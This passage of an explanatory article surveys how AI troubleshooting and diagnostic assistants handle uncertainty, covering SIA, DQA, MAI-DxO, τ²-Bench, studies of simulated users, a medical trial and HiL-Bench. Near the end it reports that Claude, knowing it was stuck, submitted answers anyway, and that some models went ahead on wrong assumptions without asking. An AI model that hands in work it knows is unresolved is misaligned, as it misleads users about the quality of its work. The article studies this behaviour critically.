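The questions stop after 20, or earlier if the model can find no new or useful one, or if both diagnoses agree and no specific rival diagnosis remains untested. The program has no confidence threshold for stopping and, unlike Microsoft's printer troubleshooter, doesn't compare the value of an answer with the user's time.

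The Diagnostic Reasoner's choice then stands by default. To replace it, the Hypothesis Investigator must cite something the user reported. Another call to the model compares the two diagnoses, labelled only A and B, and a separate check verifies the cited evidence.

### How far one answer can move the weights

After each informative answer, SIA updates the weight of every cause:

new weight = old weight × factor ÷ the sum of (old weight × factor) over all causes

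This has the form of Bayes' rule, but the factor comes from the model's estimate of how well the answer fits each cause. The program limits the effect of any one answer by keeping the largest factor to at most twice the smallest. If the user doesn't know the answer, the weights stay the same.

The limit makes a large difference when a test is decisive. For example, the nightly job's user might report an open port, and SIA would count that as evidence against a firewall block, using the largest contrast it allows.

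| Cause | Before the report | Bayes' rule, reliable report | Bayes' rule, one user in five on the wrong machine | SIA's limited update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: setting read in milliseconds | 45% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| B: firewall block | 35% | 0% | 10% | 21% |
| C: overloaded database | 20% | 31% | 28% | 24% |

The limit partly protects against a false report, but here it leaves the firewall twice as probable as it should be, even if a fifth of users test the wrong machine. If the report is reliable and an assistant orders the repairs by SIA's weights and the repair times, it will send users to the firewall before the database. That wastes 20 minutes in 31% of the remaining cases, or about 6 minutes on average. Marozzo and Liò describe the weights as rough measures of plausibility, not calibrated probabilities, and don't use them alone to choose the diagnosis.

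An answer can also add one cause to the list, provided the program can name a component and quote the words that support it. The new cause starts with a weight of 0.15, and the other weights shrink in proportion. An "other cause" entry covers anything missing from the list. It resembles the "leak" in Microsoft's printer models, but the leak could lead to a service call, whereas SIA must always end by naming a specific cause.

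### A user's guess is a weak kind of evidence

Before it starts, SIA separates what the user observed, such as "The pump hums but does not start", from what the user believes, such as "I think the non-return valve is faulty". The user's guess may go on the list of possible causes, but it doesn't count as evidence for itself.

Marozzo and Liò tested this on ten cases, running each once as written and once with a plausible but wrong guess added to the description. With the guess added, the average diagnosis score fell from 80 to 76 out of 100, and the number of exactly correct diagnoses fell from six to five. In two of the ten cases, SIA chose the user's wrong guess as the cause. Ten cases are far too few to estimate how often this would happen. They also tested only SIA, so the results don't show that separating guesses from observations caused them.

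Ignoring a user's guess entirely may also be too strict. Suppose users blame the database in 60% of the cases where it caused the nightly job to fail and in 30% of the others. When a user blames it, the probability of a database overload should rise from 20% to 33%. A misread unit would still be the most likely cause, at 37.5%, and correcting the setting would still be the first fix to try.

An assistant can often get more from a guess by asking what prompted it:

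> "What makes you suspect the database?"

A reply such as "a dashboard showed it at full load at two in the morning" is an observation about the night of the failure. "It's usually the database" describes only past failures, which the assistant may already have taken into account.

### Questions added more than longer reasoning

For the main test, Marozzo and Liò collected 303 forum threads in which someone described a technical problem and later reported a solution. They chose 100 with plenty of diagnostic detail and a clear outcome. A language model simulated the user, answering questions using what the thread contained before the solution appeared.

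A score of 100 required naming both the right component and how it failed. Naming only the right subsystem earned about 75, and naming only the right broad area earned about 50. Because the scores include partial credit, an average of 79 doesn't mean that 79% of the diagnoses were correct.

The comparison included two known methods adapted for diagnosis. ReAct alternates between written reasoning and questions, while Tree of Thoughts develops several lines of reasoning and drops the weaker ones. The "best cause on the list" column shows the score each method would have received if someone who knew the answer had picked from its recorded causes.

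| Method | Questions asked | Causes recorded | Best cause on the list | Cause chosen (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 4.3 | 81.2 | 67.3 (59.3–75.0) |
| Reasoning without questions | 0 | 4.5 | 81.0 | 67.5 (58.5–76.0) |
| Five questions | 5.0 | 4.5 | 83.3 | 72.3 (64.7–79.5) |
| Free questioning | 3.7 | – | – | 72.8 (66.8–79.8) |
| ReAct | 2.8 | 12.7 | 86.5 | 69.0 (60.5–77.0) |
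| Tree of Thoughts | 2.5 | 21.0 | 84.0 | 61.5 (52.5–70.0) |
| SIA | 5.2 | 9.0 | 89.2 | 79.2 (72.7–83.7) |

Comparing explanations at length without asking anything raised the score by only 0.2 points over a direct answer, while asking questions raised it by about 5 points. If the description leaves out whether the motor hums, the model can't work that out by thinking longer.

The five-question method asked almost as many questions as SIA but scored 6.9 points lower, so the number of questions doesn't explain SIA's lead. Marozzo and Liò removed one part of SIA at a time to see which parts mattered.

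| Part removed | Best cause on the list | Cause chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2 | 79.2 |
| Updating the weights | 88.5 | 78.5 |
| Adding causes after an answer | 79.3 | 76.5 |
| Final comparison of two diagnoses | 89.2 | 76.0 |
| Follow-up questions after the interview | 85.0 | 75.0 |
| Search for weakening observations | 85.5 | 74.0 |
| Structured list and its investigation | 84.7 | 72.8 |

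Updating the weights made little difference. Searching for observations against the leading cause and the structured investigation each made much more difference. Without the structured investigation, SIA scored the same as free questioning. Before any questions were answered, SIA's list scored slightly lower than the direct answer's, at 79.3 against 81.2. Most of its later advantage came from causes the model added after it received the answers, so questions helped it generate causes as well as choose between them.

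These differences are uncertain. The intervals for SIA and free questioning overlap, and Marozzo and Liò tested both methods on the same cases but give no interval for the difference between them. The smaller effects in the second table could easily be due to chance.

Gemini 3.8 Flash investigated the cases, played the users and graded the answers. It may ask questions that suit its own way of answering, or favour diagnoses worded as it would word them. SIA also beat free questioning by 6.2 points with GPT-5.6 Terra as the investigator and by 7.7 with Claude Sonnet 5, so its lead doesn't depend on Gemini investigating. But Gemini still played the user and graded the answers in those runs, and scores were lower overall than when it investigated. The results don't show whether Gemini was the better investigator or benefited from grading its own answers.

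The correct answers have a weakness too, because they are the solutions people reported on the forum. Someone who replaced a capacitor and saw the pump start may have fixed a loose wire while fitting the new part.

### Having the right cause on the list and not choosing it

The best item on the direct answer's list scored 81.2, but the item the model chose scored 67.3. The best item also scored slightly higher than SIA's final diagnosis, even though the model had asked no questions before giving the direct answer. A model that gives only its top choice can therefore leave out a better answer that it has already generated.

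This is a good reason to state the alternatives, but users could not expect to score 81.2, because the evaluator picked the best item by looking at the solution. Marozzo and Liò point out that the right cause may be on the list while the observation needed to recognise it is missing from the conversation. The gap therefore reflects both missing evidence and poor choices from the evidence available.

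*Correct but Unselectable* gives a formula for this situation, when the final answer has to come from the list:

share of cases solved = share with the right answer on the list × share of those in which the model picks it

SIA listed the right cause in eight of the ten forum cases without a misleading guess and chose it in six of those eight, so it was right in 60% of cases overall. A longer list could have helped only in the two cases where the right cause was missing. Further evidence or a better choice could have helped only in the two where SIA listed the right cause but chose another.

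*Correct but Unselectable* (2026) developed this formula for programs that generate several answers and then select one, but it also fits medical diagnosis. The doctors' reference service epocrates reports that a language model, given 143 difficult published cases, listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of them and ranked it first in 52%. The model therefore ranked the correct diagnosis first in about two thirds of the cases where it had listed it.

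Thinking of the right cause can be harder than picking it from a list. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of how language models infer explanations, includes a test on medical cases with the possible diagnoses supplied. The strongest model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 79.75% of cases and among its top three in 98.7%. When models had to produce the diagnoses themselves, the highest top-three rate was 63%. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a similar weakness in 21 models tested on 29 standard cases. The models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the alternatives. An assistant's list of causes can therefore omit the real one even when it looks thorough.

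Gathering more evidence helps only if it helps tell the possible causes apart. In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026), which tested models on rare diseases, models had more complete information when they diagnosed correctly than when they failed. But *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), which let seven models run experiments involving genes, found no such benefit from simply running more experiments. Models reached the right diagnosis in 26% of sessions with more experiments than was typical for that model, compared with 29% of the other sessions. *DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviews, describes models that collected evidence for their working diagnosis and still chose the wrong disorder. Evidence that fits the leading explanation may fit the alternatives equally well, which is why SIA looks for observations that would count against the leading explanation.

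### Old tickets as a source of causes

SIA's list of possible causes comes from the model's general knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues built DQA to draw possible causes from a company's own records, which may hold more than 100,000 solved tickets.

The software first converts the user's description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It finds the 100 closest tickets and sorts them into about five groups by comparing how support staff resolved them. Tickets with different symptoms can therefore end up in one group if the same fix solved them. Each group stands for a possible root cause, and its weight is:

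weight of a cause = number of retrieved tickets in its group ÷ number of retrieved tickets in all groups

Suppose the nightly job's description brings up 100 tickets. Of these, 52 ended with a firewall change, 38 with work on an overloaded database and 10 with a corrected time unit, so the weights are 0.52, 0.38 and 0.10. The language model receives these totals and a few representative tickets instead of all 100 tickets, many of which are nearly identical.

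Throughout the conversation, DQA also records its current explanation, the symptoms reported so far, relevant help articles and the possible causes. It rewrites each user reply as a complete search query, so that "still broken" becomes a description of what is still broken. It then searches again and recalculates the weights from the new tickets.

The model uses this record to choose among DQA's three types of action: clarifying questions, investigative steps and proposed resolutions. It chooses without a formula, and DQA doesn't calculate how long each action will take the user. The model tends to move from questions towards resolutions as the weights concentrate on fewer causes.

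### What the ticket weights leave out

A ticket weight measures how common a resolution was among similar records, which may differ from the probability of that cause. For example, people who correct a time unit themselves never open a ticket, so the records will contain too few of these cases. If the real probabilities in the nightly job are still 45%, 35% and 20%, trying the fixes in order of ticket weight would take 48.25 minutes on average, about twice the 24 minutes of the best order. Ordering the fixes by ticket weight divided by repair time would reduce the average to 31.25 minutes, so accounting for repair time helps even when the weights are poor.

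Some tickets record what staff did but not what was wrong. If a restart temporarily fixed both an overloaded database and a stuck program, the tickets may end up in one group called "restart". Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that poorly documented resolutions can make the causes hard to tell apart.

Recalculating the weights from a new search also differs from updating them with a test result. A reliable port test that succeeds rules out a firewall block, but a search that includes the words "port open" may still return firewall tickets, because they discuss ports too. The language model then has to detect that the weights contradict the recorded test result.

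New faults are harder still. If a software upgrade last night changed the setting's unit from seconds to milliseconds, no old ticket will describe the change, but the weights of the retrieved groups will still add up to 100%. DQA can learn about the fault once staff have solved it and closed a ticket, but that is too late to help the first user who reports it. An assistant that reserves some probability for unlisted causes could reserve more when the closest tickets don't resemble the new problem.

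### Four versions on 150 support cases

Kapoor and colleagues turned 150 real IT support conversations, most of them about permissions and access, into simulated ones. Each scenario set in advance what every action would reveal, so the simulated user couldn't just agree that a fix had worked. The simulated users did not know the root cause. Some struggled to describe the problem, some were in a hurry, and others objected to repeating steps they had already tried.

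| Version | Success | Required facts found | Required steps given | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket search with the user's own words | 40.4% | 86% | 73% | 8.2 |
| Ticket search with rewritten queries | 41.3% | 86% | 73% | 8.4 |
| The same, with tickets grouped by cause | 53.8% | 90% | 80% | 6.5 |
| DQA, which also keeps a diagnostic record | 78.7% | 99% | 94% | 3.9 |

Grouping the tickets added 12.5 percentage points, and the diagnostic record added another 24.9. All versions used the same language model and the same tickets, so the comparison is good evidence that organising what is already known can matter more than finding more documents. Without the record, the model had to recover the state of the investigation from the conversation at every turn.

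The difference looks larger in the success rates than in the other columns because a case counted as a success only if the system found every required fact, gave every required step and avoided one specified mistake. The version with rewritten queries found 86% of the facts but succeeded in only 41.3% of cases. A missing step may be a small gap for the user or may leave their system broken.

In another respect, the criterion was lenient, because a case counted as a success if the system met the requirements at any turn, even if the conversation continued afterwards. In the nightly job example, an assistant could mention the right correction early on, then have the user spend 40 minutes working on the database, and still be counted as successful. A language model judged the results, and its judgments may not have matched those of experienced support staff.

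Fewer turns don't necessarily mean less work. The assistant may ask for a unit suffix in one turn and for a test that needs a colleague's access in another, so four turns can take longer than eight. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test DQA with real people, who are less predictable than its simulated users. A telecom benchmark shows in more detail how faithful simulated users are.

### A medical panel that counts the cost of tests

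Microsoft's medical system MAI-DxO also considers several causes at once, but it takes the cost of investigation into account. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which one model plays five doctors. Together they keep a list of the three most likely diagnoses, choose tests that distinguish between them, challenge the leading diagnosis, look for cheaper tests and check the panel's work.

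The 304 test cases came from a medical journal, and another model revealed each finding only on request. OpenAI's o3, now an old model, solved 78.6% of the cases by itself at an average cost of $7,850 per case. With the panel, it solved 81.9% at $4,735. Only the saving was statistically significant. Similarly, keeping a list of causes may help an IT assistant more by avoiding unnecessary tests than by improving its diagnoses.

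One patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and the case cost $795.

The benchmark charges a flat $300 for a series of such questions, however many the system asks, which makes them look especially cheap. It also invents a plausible result for any test missing from the original case, but a user with a broken server will often have no answer. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), a newer version of the system solved 83% of the difficult cases, compared with 36% for individual doctors who could consult references.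 Those cases were simulated too, and Microsoft plans a study with hospital patients.

### When a list helps the user

A list helps when the user recognises something on it. Suppose reading the three causes of the nightly job's failure takes half a minute. In half of the cases where the firewall or the database is at fault, the user reads the list, remembers a recent change or a heavy overnight report, and goes straight to the right repair. In all other cases, the user starts with the setting. The average time falls from 24 minutes to about 21.1, slightly less than with the port test.

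But a list can also lead users to recognize a cause that isn't there. If one in ten of the users whose database is healthy start with the 40-minute database repair because the list made it seem plausible, this adds 3.2 minutes to the average and cancels the benefit.

A list without a recommended order is much worse for a user who recognises nothing. Trying the three fixes in random order would take about 41 minutes on average, compared with 24 in the best order. The assistant should therefore say where to start and what would change its advice:

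> "I'd start by changing 30 to 30s, which takes about five minutes. Before you do, did anyone change the firewall yesterday, or did a large report run on the database last night? If so, I'd look there first."

This message lists all three causes, but the user doesn't have to rank them. Its questions are about events the user may remember, rather than which technical explanation sounds right. A caller who couldn't find the printer's image counts would have struggled with a bare list of faulty components.

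Longer lists seem to add little. In the forum cases, Tree of Thoughts recorded 21 causes on average, and its best one scored 84.0. The direct answer gave four or five causes, and its best one scored 2.8 points lower. A user would have to read about 17 more causes for that small improvement. Causes that call for the same next step can share one entry until separating them would change what the user does.

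Some people value seeing the alternatives. Ten technically trained participants tried four of Marozzo and Liò's methods on problems of their own and rated them from 1 to 5. They rated SIA above the direct answer for handling ambiguity (4.5 to 2.8) and trust (4.5 to 2.9), but below it for time efficiency (3.0 to 4.8). The ratings don't show whether the diagnoses were right, so the additional trust may not have been deserved. People without technical training might also have found the comparison of causes harder to follow.

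The assistant may not need to list the possible causes before suggesting a quick, reversible fix. The list matters more when the next repair is slow or risky, or when the assistant hands the case to an engineer. The engineer needs to know which causes remain, what evidence counts against the others and which fixes the user has already tried.

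## A telecom benchmark in which the user holds half the controls

In the tests of SIA and DQA, the simulated user's answers came from a forum thread or a prewritten scenario. A customer with a broken phone also has to take steps such as restarting it or changing a setting, which a support agent can't do remotely. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *τ²-Bench*, for this shared work, which they call dual control. Most of them worked at Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents.

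In the benchmark's telecom domain, the AI agent works for a phone company and has 13 tools for reading and changing account records, such as a customer's plan, bills and data use. A simulated user, played by GPT-4.1 in the original experiments, has 30 tools for a simulated phone, half for reading its status and half for changing it. The agent can't see the phone and the user can't see the company's records, so each depends on the other's messages. In the earlier τ-bench, which covers retail and airline tasks, the simulated user could only send messages.

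### Two players who each see part of the system

Barres and colleagues model the task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. A decision process is a series of actions that can change the state of a system and earn a reward. It is Markov if the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. Here the state includes the account records, the phone's settings and the full conversation history. The process is partially observable because the agent and the user each see only part of this state, and decentralised because each chooses their own actions from what they have seen.

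On each turn, the assistant or the user either uses a tool or sends a message. Only the player who used the tool sees its result, while a message goes to the other player. They share one reward, which depends on whether the problem is solved.

The nightly job has the same structure if the assistant can read the monitoring system but only the user can log in to the job's server. The assistant must then message the user to learn about that server or change anything on it.

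### Building a task from small faults

Barres and colleagues build each task from small faults. Each fault comes with code to create it, code to repair it and code to check the result. For example, the first might turn on airplane mode, the second turn it off, and the third check that the phone has service.

The faults fall into 15 groups. A task contains at most one fault from each group, so it can't combine faults that exclude each other. The combinations produce 2,285 tasks covering three complaints: no service, faulty mobile data and picture messages that won't send. The researchers selected 114 of these tasks, each with between two and nine faults. Software confirms that the listed repairs solve every task and that the problem remains until all of them are done.

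Unlike the nightly job, these tasks always have several faults, so a repair can be necessary even though the phone still doesn't work afterwards.

The software scores a telecom task by checking only the final state. An agent that asks for five needless restarts before finding the fault gets the same score as one that finds it immediately.

### One call, seen from both sides

When a user's mobile data stops working, the cause may be on the phone. Mobile data may be switched off, a data-saving mode may be on, or the traffic may be going through a slow VPN. Only the user can check these. The user may also have used up the monthly data allowance, which only the agent can see. In one task, the agent must also find out that the user will pay for two more gigabytes but refuses to change plans.

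The paper includes a full conversation for a related case in which the customer has no service and so cannot make calls or use mobile data. The phone has two faults: airplane mode is on, and the SIM card, which identifies the customer to the network, is loose.

| Step | What the user sees | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| The user reports the problem and gives a name and number | "No Service" | The complaint and, from the records, an active account |
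| The agent asks about airplane mode and signal bars | Airplane mode on, SIM card invalid, no signal | Airplane mode is on and there is no signal |
| The agent asks the user to turn airplane mode off | Airplane mode off, still no signal | There is still no signal |
| The agent asks for the SIM card's status | SIM card invalid or not recognised | The SIM card is invalid or not recognised |
| The agent asks the user to take the SIM card out and put it back | Full signal | The phone works |

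The user's screen already showed the SIM fault at the second step, but the user reported only the two other items the agent had asked about. If the agent had asked for everything on the screen, it could have gone straight from airplane mode to the SIM card. The administrator who reported only one of two ports also left out evidence, but he did so because of his own mistaken theory.

Barres and colleagues also print a run of the same task in which the agent controls the phone directly. That agent read the whole screen, including the line about the SIM card, but still checked the SIM card separately later. It performed the same four operations on the phone in the same order, so in this case the missing line made no difference to the diagnosis.

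### Failures of reasoning and failures of communication

Each agent received a manual describing the common faults and their repairs. In the first results, from June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49% of the telecom tasks, o4-mini 42% and GPT-4.1 34%. GPT-4.1 did better on tasks where the user could only talk, solving 74% of those in retail and 56% of those in airline.

To find out why agents failed, the researchers tested GPT-4.1 and o4-mini under different conditions. In one, the agent had all the tools, including those for the phone, and worked without a user. GPT-4.1's success rate was about 52%, 18 percentage points higher than when it had to guide the user, and o4-mini's was about 67%, 25 points higher.

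In another condition, the agent received the correct sequence of actions for both itself and the user, so it no longer had to diagnose the problem but still had to guide the user. Both models did better than in the normal condition, and o4-mini improved more than GPT-4.1. A more detailed manual helped slightly in the normal condition but lowered the scores of agents that already had the correct sequence, perhaps because the extra instructions were confusing.

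In Barres and colleagues' results, reasoning seems to have been at least as large a problem as communication and coordination, though they conclude that the latter two are more critical bottlenecks. GPT-4.1 failed 66% of tasks with a user and 48% when it controlled everything. If the tasks it failed alone were among those it failed with a user, nearly three quarters of its failures with a user would have happened anyway. For o4-mini, the share is 57%.

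Some of the gap may have other causes. The agent working alone received a ticket that summarised the problem and stated what would count as a solution, so it started with a clearer description. Annotators also found errors by the simulated user in eight of the 50 telecom conversations they read, including three that made the task impossible to complete. The error rate was higher in the retail domain, at 40%, probably because no simulated device limited what the user could claim.

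Agents struggled with long repairs whether they worked alone or guided a user. When they had to guide a user, their success rate fell close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Working alone raised it by 30 to 40 percentage points on short tasks but by less than 20 on long ones.

The user's personality also mattered. Agents generally did better with a patient office administrator than with a retired librarian who found technical terms confusing and shared information only when asked. But users with no described personality were about as hard to help as the librarian, or harder.

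### Near-perfect scores and new tests

Newer models have surpassed these scores. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 at 99.1%, followed by GLM-4.7-Flash at 98.8%. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* gives 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The telecom domain is saturated. Even small models solve nearly every task, so the scores no longer show which model is better.

If an agent scores 99% in normal use, its communication gap with this simulated user can be at most about one point. But this user is unusually easy to guide. It is instructed to use a tool only when the agent asks, to request one action at a time if the agent asks for several, and never to invent a result. The printer customer, by contrast, received two requests at once and did not ask the troubleshooter to separate them.

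In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the telecom tasks in its index of model ability with a banking test from the same family. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) designed it for agents that must find the relevant rules in a large collection of documents while helping a customer. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the collection has 698 documents, and some of the tools the agent needs appear only in those documents. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of the tasks. Supplying exactly the right documents raised the success rate to only 40%, so most of the difficulty was in applying the rules.

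Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The test has changed slightly since launch, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. The latest index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* contains nine tests, none from the *τ³-Banking* family.

*τ-Voice*, a spoken version of the benchmark, adds some of the difficulties of a call centre, with simulated callers who interrupt, have accents and phone from noisy places. Sierra reports that voice agents solved 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions, compared with about 85% for the best text agents that reason before answering. Failures often began when an agent misheard a name or email address and couldn't identify the customer. Repeating the spelling to the caller before searching the records would catch some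 of these errors.

### Simulated users make the work easier

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated users behave like people. They had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 retail and airline tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people. It had a higher success rate with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

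People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, while GPT-4o, when simulating users, did so in 1%. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns and people in 15%. A simulator might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a person might give only a first name and ask for help with a return. The agent then has to ask for the rest, and a simulated conversation may not test whether it can.

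Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had succeeded. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failures, and saw failure or only partial success in 33% of those marked as successes. The check for the telecom tasks may be closer to the user's view, because it tests whether the phone works.

Making a simulator less helpful doesn't necessarily make it more realistic. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes models trained on real conversations to write like users, which substantially lower the scores of the assistants they talk to. Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with people. But these models resembled people less than most of the others, and one sometimes introduced itself as a customer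 service agent. The researchers think the agent did worse because the specialised models couldn't follow their instructions.

A smaller study suggests that simulators can also make tasks look too hard. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user, so the average success rate in those runs was 50%. With American participants the average was 45.2%, but the gaps were larger at some difficulty levels and ran in opposite directions. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of the simulated runs, it succeeded with 39%.

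Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks may be due to chance. Five failures in a row are often partly bad luck, so a task with that record would tend to do better in any new set of runs, even with the same simulator. This effect can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%.

The agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. Across all retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Seshadri and colleagues also found that the agent succeeded with 50.6% of American participants who spoke Standard American English but only 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulator's results also predicted the agent's success less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

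*UserProxyBench* (2026) measures whether the simulated user follows its instructions. In nearly a quarter of successful runs on τ-bench tasks, the simulated user broke its instructions, so some of those successes may be undeserved. Even a simulated user that always followed its instructions could be much more patient than a person.

Real users can also give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's simulated user ends the conversation only when it reaches its goal. Some of the printer company's customers refused to troubleshoot at all.

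Suppose the nightly job's user gives up after 45 minutes. Trying the repairs without any tests takes 65 minutes when the database is overloaded, so this plan solves only 80% of cases in time. Running the port test first reduces the overloaded case to 48 minutes, which is still too long. If the user checks the unit first and runs the port test only when the unit is correct, that case takes 44 minutes, and the plan solves every case in time. A benchmark with a user who never gives up would score all three plans at 100%.

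Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for broad comparisons, with people completing a smaller set of easy and hard tasks as a check. Neither their study nor Seshadri's included the telecom tasks, where the simulated phone keeps the user's reports accurate. But accurate readings don't ensure that the user is patient or understands an instruction.

### Medical advice that got lost between model and user

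An Oxford-led trial measured how much can go wrong when real people use a capable model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in Britain descriptions of everyday medical problems, with each participant receiving up to two of ten scenarios. Participants had to choose the right level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that had influenced their choice.

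The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they would normally use at home. Each group gave 600 answers. Doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario and listed the relevant conditions. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one from the list.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients.

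| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

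Information was lost in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, compared with 94.9% when they were given the whole scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest.

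Participants then left roughly half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. An IT assistant that lists three causes without saying which to try first may likewise leave its user choosing little better than at random.

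The simulated patients did not reveal how large these losses were. Their results were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. How well they named conditions in a scenario had no measurable relationship to how well people did, so a developer could not have relied on them to find the scenarios that would confuse the public.

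The participants used the models in 2024, and much stronger ones are now available. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but Bean and colleagues warn that higher scores on medical tests might not help users. The participants were also reading about an invented illness, so unlike real patients, they couldn't notice a symptom that the description left out.

Developers of a troubleshooting assistant could run a similar comparison by giving the model the complete record of a solved fault, then having people with ordinary technical knowledge work through the same fault with the model's help. If the model finds the cause from the record but the people don't repair the system, the transcripts should show whether the model failed to ask for a fact or the people failed to act on the answer.

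## Coding tasks with a missing detail

Users in the medical trial often left out symptoms, and many conversations ended before the model learned about them. Several benchmarks test more directly whether a model notices missing information. Their designers remove a detail from a task that models can solve and let the model ask for it.

### How HiL-Bench removes details and scores questions

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI development. In half of the 300 tasks, an agent must change the code of a large software project, and in the other half it must write a database query to answer a question written in ordinary language. The researchers chose tasks that leading models could usually solve, and trained annotators then added three to five gaps, called blockers, to each.

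A necessary value is missing in 42% of the blockers. For example, one question is about the number of "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, which people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

Most of these gaps are hard to see before the work begins. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 11% of the blockers when it could read the database questions but not look at the database, and 61% when it had access to the database.

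The agent can ask questions of a simulated colleague, a language model that has the list of blockers. If a question targets one of them, the colleague gives the exact answer. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and each question can resolve only one blocker.

An agent could still try asking about everything, so the score, Ask-F1, combines two measures:

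precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score stays close to the lower of precision and recall. In a task with five blockers, an agent that resolves four of them by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. If it resolved the same four with five questions, it would score 80%. An agent that asks one good question and guesses the rest would score 33%. The formula counts every question equally, though, whether the answer takes the user five seconds or an hour.

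### Success with and without the details

The models solved almost no tasks when details were missing and they had nobody to ask, because the researchers kept only tasks that models solved at most 5% of the time in this condition. The table shows the other two conditions. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when able to ask | Blockers resolved | Questions that were relevant |
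|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
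| GPT-5.3-Codex | Coding | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

The success rates understate how well the models asked questions, because a task fails if even one blocker remains. An agent with an 80% chance of resolving each of four independent blockers would resolve all four only 41% of the time.

The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and usually proceeded on a wrong assumption. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about the results, stresses that in 45% of its "alignment failures", Claude recognised it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. That figure represents nine of 20 failures on database tasks, in runs where Claude had nobody to ask. When it could ask, the count was eight of 20, so the pattern may be real, but the evidence is limited.

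Newer models do much better. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page now lists Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. Meta, which develops the Muse models, bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

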